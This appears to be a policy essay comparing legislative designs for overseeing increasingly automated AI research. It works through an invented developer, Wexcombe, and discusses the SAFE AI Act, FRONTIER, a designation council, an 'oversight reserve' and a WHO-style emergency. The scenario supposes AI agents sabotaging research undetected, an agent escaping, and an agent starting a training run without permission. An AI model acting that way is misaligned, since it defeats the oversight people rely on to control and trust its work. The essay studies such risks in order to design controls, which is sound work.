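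The SAFE AI Act has been described as the first bill to directly address recursive self-improvement. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI standards office, limit how fast companies' capabilities grow or the resources they put into development. CAISI could also require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which would in effect let it ban fully automated research. The draft sets no level of automation at which CAISI must act, so the agency would have discretion, like the US financial council, rather than a formula to follow. But CAISI could use this power to publish a formula without returning to Congress.

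The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes furthest. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, Reason magazine reported in November. Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. A ban needs no later designation, but it must define what it prohibits. If it covered "any AI that helps to build AI", it would outlaw tools that companies have used for years.

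The bills also differ in how a developer could challenge an order. Under the July version of FRONTIER, the developer could ask for an expedited hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to the federal courts in Washington. Each order would have to state what the developer must do to end it. Anthropic's draft would instead require the Commerce Department to persuade a court before it could stop anything. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes the draft's condition, which is much like FRONTIER's.

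According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or to independent evaluators. It would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, points out that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. In the simple model for timing a trigger, the court would have to weigh the harm of acting too early but not the harm of acting too late.

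There is a reasonable case for involving a court, because a government could use a halting power to punish a company it dislikes. But FRONTIER's hearing and judicial review offer much of the same protection while letting officials act first. After criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs promised to revise the draft's limits on state law and suggested that later proposals would address other problems.

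### Wexcombe's year

Wexcombe is an invented AI developer whose research becomes steadily more automated. Its figures illustrate how the three older designs would work and are not a forecast. The time horizon follows METR's doubling time, and the last row gives the results of oversight drills.

| Indicator | January | April | July | October | Next January |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share of research work | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 88% |
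| Time horizon of the best model | 30 hours | 53 hours | 95 hours | 170 hours | 302 hours |
| Sabotage caught in drills | 95% | 93% | 90% | 84% | 75% |

Over the year, people's share of the work falls from 50% to 12% and the share of sabotage acts that safeguards miss rises from 5% to 25%, without a dramatic change in any single quarter.

### Designating the company

Suppose Congress let a council of officials designate a developer if a loss of human control over its research could threaten the public. In April, the council's staff notice that AI does 60% of Wexcombe's research, and they write to the company. The council's members consider the automated share, the drills, the company's security and anything else they find relevant, with no fixed weights. They need a two-thirds majority to designate Wexcombe.

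If the case took as long as MetLife's, the final vote would come 17 months later, in September of the following year, long after the evidence had gone out of date. If the council relied on the April figures, Wexcombe could reasonably object that they no longer described the company. If it added the figures for the next January, Wexcombe could reasonably demand time to answer them. Either response would prolong the case.

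Wexcombe could then sue. Its best argument would be that the 88% figure, like the total of MetLife's exposures, does not predict any harm. The council could cite the drills in response, but it would also have to explain what undetected sabotage might lead to, such as a hidden flaw that later models inherit.

To leave the list, Wexcombe would need a two-thirds vote at a yearly re-evaluation. GE Capital got off the list by giving up much of its business, but Wexcombe is unlikely to undo its automation by hiring people to do the research again. When it designates Wexcombe, the council could promise to release it once the drills again catch 95% of sabotage and people approve every large training run. Wexcombe could then keep its automated researchers.

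This design makes the best use of evidence specific to one company. For example, it would suit a case where a developer had unusually poor security but an ordinary automated share. It is also the easiest of the three to stall. Wexcombe's competitors, which may be just as automated, would have no extra duties while the council dealt with Wexcombe.

### Setting a graded buffer

A design based on the countercyclical capital buffer would apply to every leading developer at once. AI companies have no equivalent of bank capital, so the rule might require an "oversight reserve", a share of computing power that each company sets aside for monitoring its AI researchers and running safety experiments. The input would be the average automated share at the leading developers. Suppose the others keep pace with Wexcombe and the guide rate rises in a straight line from zero at 50% automation to 10% at 90%:

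guide rate = 10% × (share − 50)/40.

The rate would be 2.5% of computing power in April, 5% in July, 7.5% in October and 9.5% the next January. Officials could set a different rate if they gave reasons. In October, for instance, they might set 9% instead of 7.5% because safeguards were catching less sabotage.

The authority should base the reserve on the level of automation and not copy the Basel step of subtracting a trend. If the automated share rises by ten points every quarter, it exceeds its average over the previous four quarters by a constant 25 points, so a formula based on that gap would hold the reserve constant while people did less and less of the research. Once the share had stayed at 99% for a year, the gap would be zero and the formula would remove the reserve, even though people were doing almost none of the research. Mehta's index has a similar fault because it tracks growth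 in the industry's combined risk score.

The usual year of notice would be a mistake too. A 2.5% requirement based on April's figures would take effect the following April, when the formula would already require at least 9.5%. A developer can move computing power between jobs much faster than a bank can build up capital, so a month's notice might be enough. Authorities could also copy the neutral buffer and require, say, a 5% reserve from the beginning, before anyone agreed that automation was dangerous.

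Part of the reserve could be used in an emergency, whereas Mehta's restrictions have no emergency use. If an agent escaped, Wexcombe could interrupt its safety experiments and use their computing power to trace what the agent had done and recheck the code it had written. The authority would then let the company rebuild the reserve gradually.

Companies would probably get no individual hearing because the rate would apply to all of them, though they could challenge the authority in court for acting unlawfully. A developer that had automated only 40% of its research would complain that the rate reflected other companies' automation. Individual scores, like those for global banks, would be fairer but would give each company a direct reason to understate its automation. A unit of research work has no standard definition, so a company could count AI's coding as "support" and report a much lower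 automated share.

The exit would be automatic in principle, because the rate would fall if the share fell, but in practice the rate would probably stay at or near its maximum.

### Declaring an emergency

Under a design modeled on the WHO's, an agency director would declare an emergency after hearing from an expert committee. Developers would have to report an event within 24 hours of assessing it if they answered "yes" to at least two of four questions. The questions might be whether the event seriously weakens human control, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread to other companies, and whether it could lead governments to restrict AI.

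Wexcombe might never report its rising automation. Its staff could say that everyone had expected the increase and that people still controlled the research. The quarterly figures don't clearly show when those claims become false.

Now suppose that in August one of Wexcombe's agents starts a large training run without permission. The event is unexpected, it weakens control, and other companies use similar agents. Wexcombe reports it the next day. The director consults the company, convenes the committee and declares an emergency within a week. The resulting recommendations, which last for three months, are that Wexcombe stop letting agents launch training runs and that other developers check for the same flaw.

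Wexcombe could put its case to the committee but could not appeal. That is tolerable for voluntary advice, but binding orders would need something like FRONTIER's hearing, where officials have to justify the order. FRONTIER's emergency power resembles this design in other ways, since its final orders expire after 90 days and the Secretary can renew them only on a fresh finding. But the unauthorised training run might not meet the condition for using that power, because officials would have to connect the run to an imminent risk of deaths or enormous damage.

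The recommendations expire in November. Wexcombe has fixed the flaw, so the director ends the emergency. The procedure has dealt well with the accident but has not addressed rising automation, even though AI now does more of the research than it did in August. The director could instead declare the automation itself an emergency, but would then have to keep renewing the declaration, as the WHO has done with polio.

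### Decision times and the pace of AI

The next table compares these procedures with METR's doubling time of 3.6 months. The multiples are also only illustrative, because they are calculated as if this pace continues.

| Step | Time | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act: wait before most measures apply | 18 months | 5.0 | 32-fold |
| MetLife: first notice to designation | 17 months | 4.7 | 26-fold |
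| MetLife: lawsuit to ruling | 14.5 months | 4.0 | 16-fold |
| Bank buffer: usual notice of an increase | 12 months | 3.3 | 10-fold |
| WHO: life of temporary recommendations | 3 months | 0.8 | 1.8-fold |
| FRONTIER Act: life of a provisional order | 45 days | 0.4 | 1.3-fold |

If Wexcombe got its first notice in April, its best model could then handle 53-hour tasks. By the final vote, the figure would be about 1,400 hours, or eight months of full-time work. That extrapolation is too long to rely on, and a tenfold longer horizon does not mean ten times as much automation or danger. The comparison shows only how much the evidence could change while a case was pending.

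Designation could also take less time than MetLife's 17 months, because the US council spent much of that period gathering evidence from the company. An authority that already received standard figures every month could start with most of the evidence. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a proposed federal framework, suggests that government assessors might be faster and more independent than private ones while there are only about five frontier labs. It also warns that an approval requirement would be only as effective as CAISI's ability to keep up with every release.

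Delay does less harm if some duties apply in the meantime, as they do under the EU's presumption. The SAFE draft's 18-month delay is more worrying because most duties would not apply during that time, which Hashim and colleagues call the draft's biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary's power to halt models would begin almost immediately, so officials could respond to an emergency well before they had most of their ordinary powers. The White House's Super Intelligence Force is moving faster, with a December 31 deadline for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors.

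Short orders also make it reasonable to act on weaker evidence. Suppose officials should impose a two-year restriction once the danger is more than 10% likely. A needless 45-day order would do roughly a sixteenth as much damage as a needless two-year one, so the threshold would fall to about 0.7%, provided 45 days were long enough to find and fix the problem. That might be enough time for a faulty permission system, but almost certainly not for a gradual loss of human understanding, and officials would then need to renew the order repeatedly.

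### A trend with no natural end

All three designs come from fields where the danger can pass, whereas the automation of AI research may continue until people do very little of it. An emergency that never ends no longer works as a warning, and a buffer that never falls is a permanent requirement. On this view, legislators should write ordinary permanent rules instead of triggers.

The objection is strong against the WHO design, which depends on events being extraordinary, but weaker against graded duties. The surcharges on global banks have been in place since the previous decade, even though nobody expects large banks to disappear, and the neutral capital buffer applies in ordinary years too. A permanent minimum can coexist with higher levels that depend on indicators. Permanent rules alone would be either too strict for Wexcombe in its first January or too lax for it a year later.

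However, the grades need an open-ended scale. The guide rate for the oversight reserve stops rising at 90% automation, even though the last few percentage points could speed up research a lot. A better scale would add a step each time the human share of the work halved, from 50% to 25%, then to 12.5%, and so on. Wexcombe would pass two steps in its year. A company would always have a higher step to avoid, just as banks have the empty top bucket on the list of global banks. But a human share of 2% would be very hard to tell apart from one of 1%, so the highest steps might need other evidence.

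Periodic renewal would address a different problem, that officials might leave outdated rules in place, but it would also create regular chances to drop a rule that is still useful. If every quarterly renewal had a 95% chance of passing, the rule would have only a 54% chance of surviving three years. Congress could reduce this risk by making officials renew the level of the duty rather than the duty itself. If they failed to agree, the existing level would continue.

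The think tank Americans for Responsible Innovation would go further. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes that federal safety standards never fall below a level already set. This would suit a danger that only grows, and it would keep a hostile administration from weakening the standards. But officials will make mistakes in regulating something so new, and this provision would make an excessive standard permanent. It would also remove the off-ramp, unless the standard itself let companies earn lighter duties.

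Such an off-ramp is possible because the danger can fall while automation stays high. If Wexcombe's safeguards again caught 95% of sabotage, its duties could become lighter even though AI still did 88% of the work. According to Parekh, Amodei's plan applies similar reasoning to new models. It would set capability thresholds above which a company could not train or deploy a model without matching gains in safety and security. Amodei (2026) had argued in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, for slower progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up.

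This gives a designation a natural end after all, but only for the danger of lost oversight, because better drills do not make sudden jumps in capability smaller. The drills would also have to be hard to manipulate. A company that designed its own could choose forms of sabotage it already knew how to catch, so an outside evaluator should choose the sabotage and change it often.
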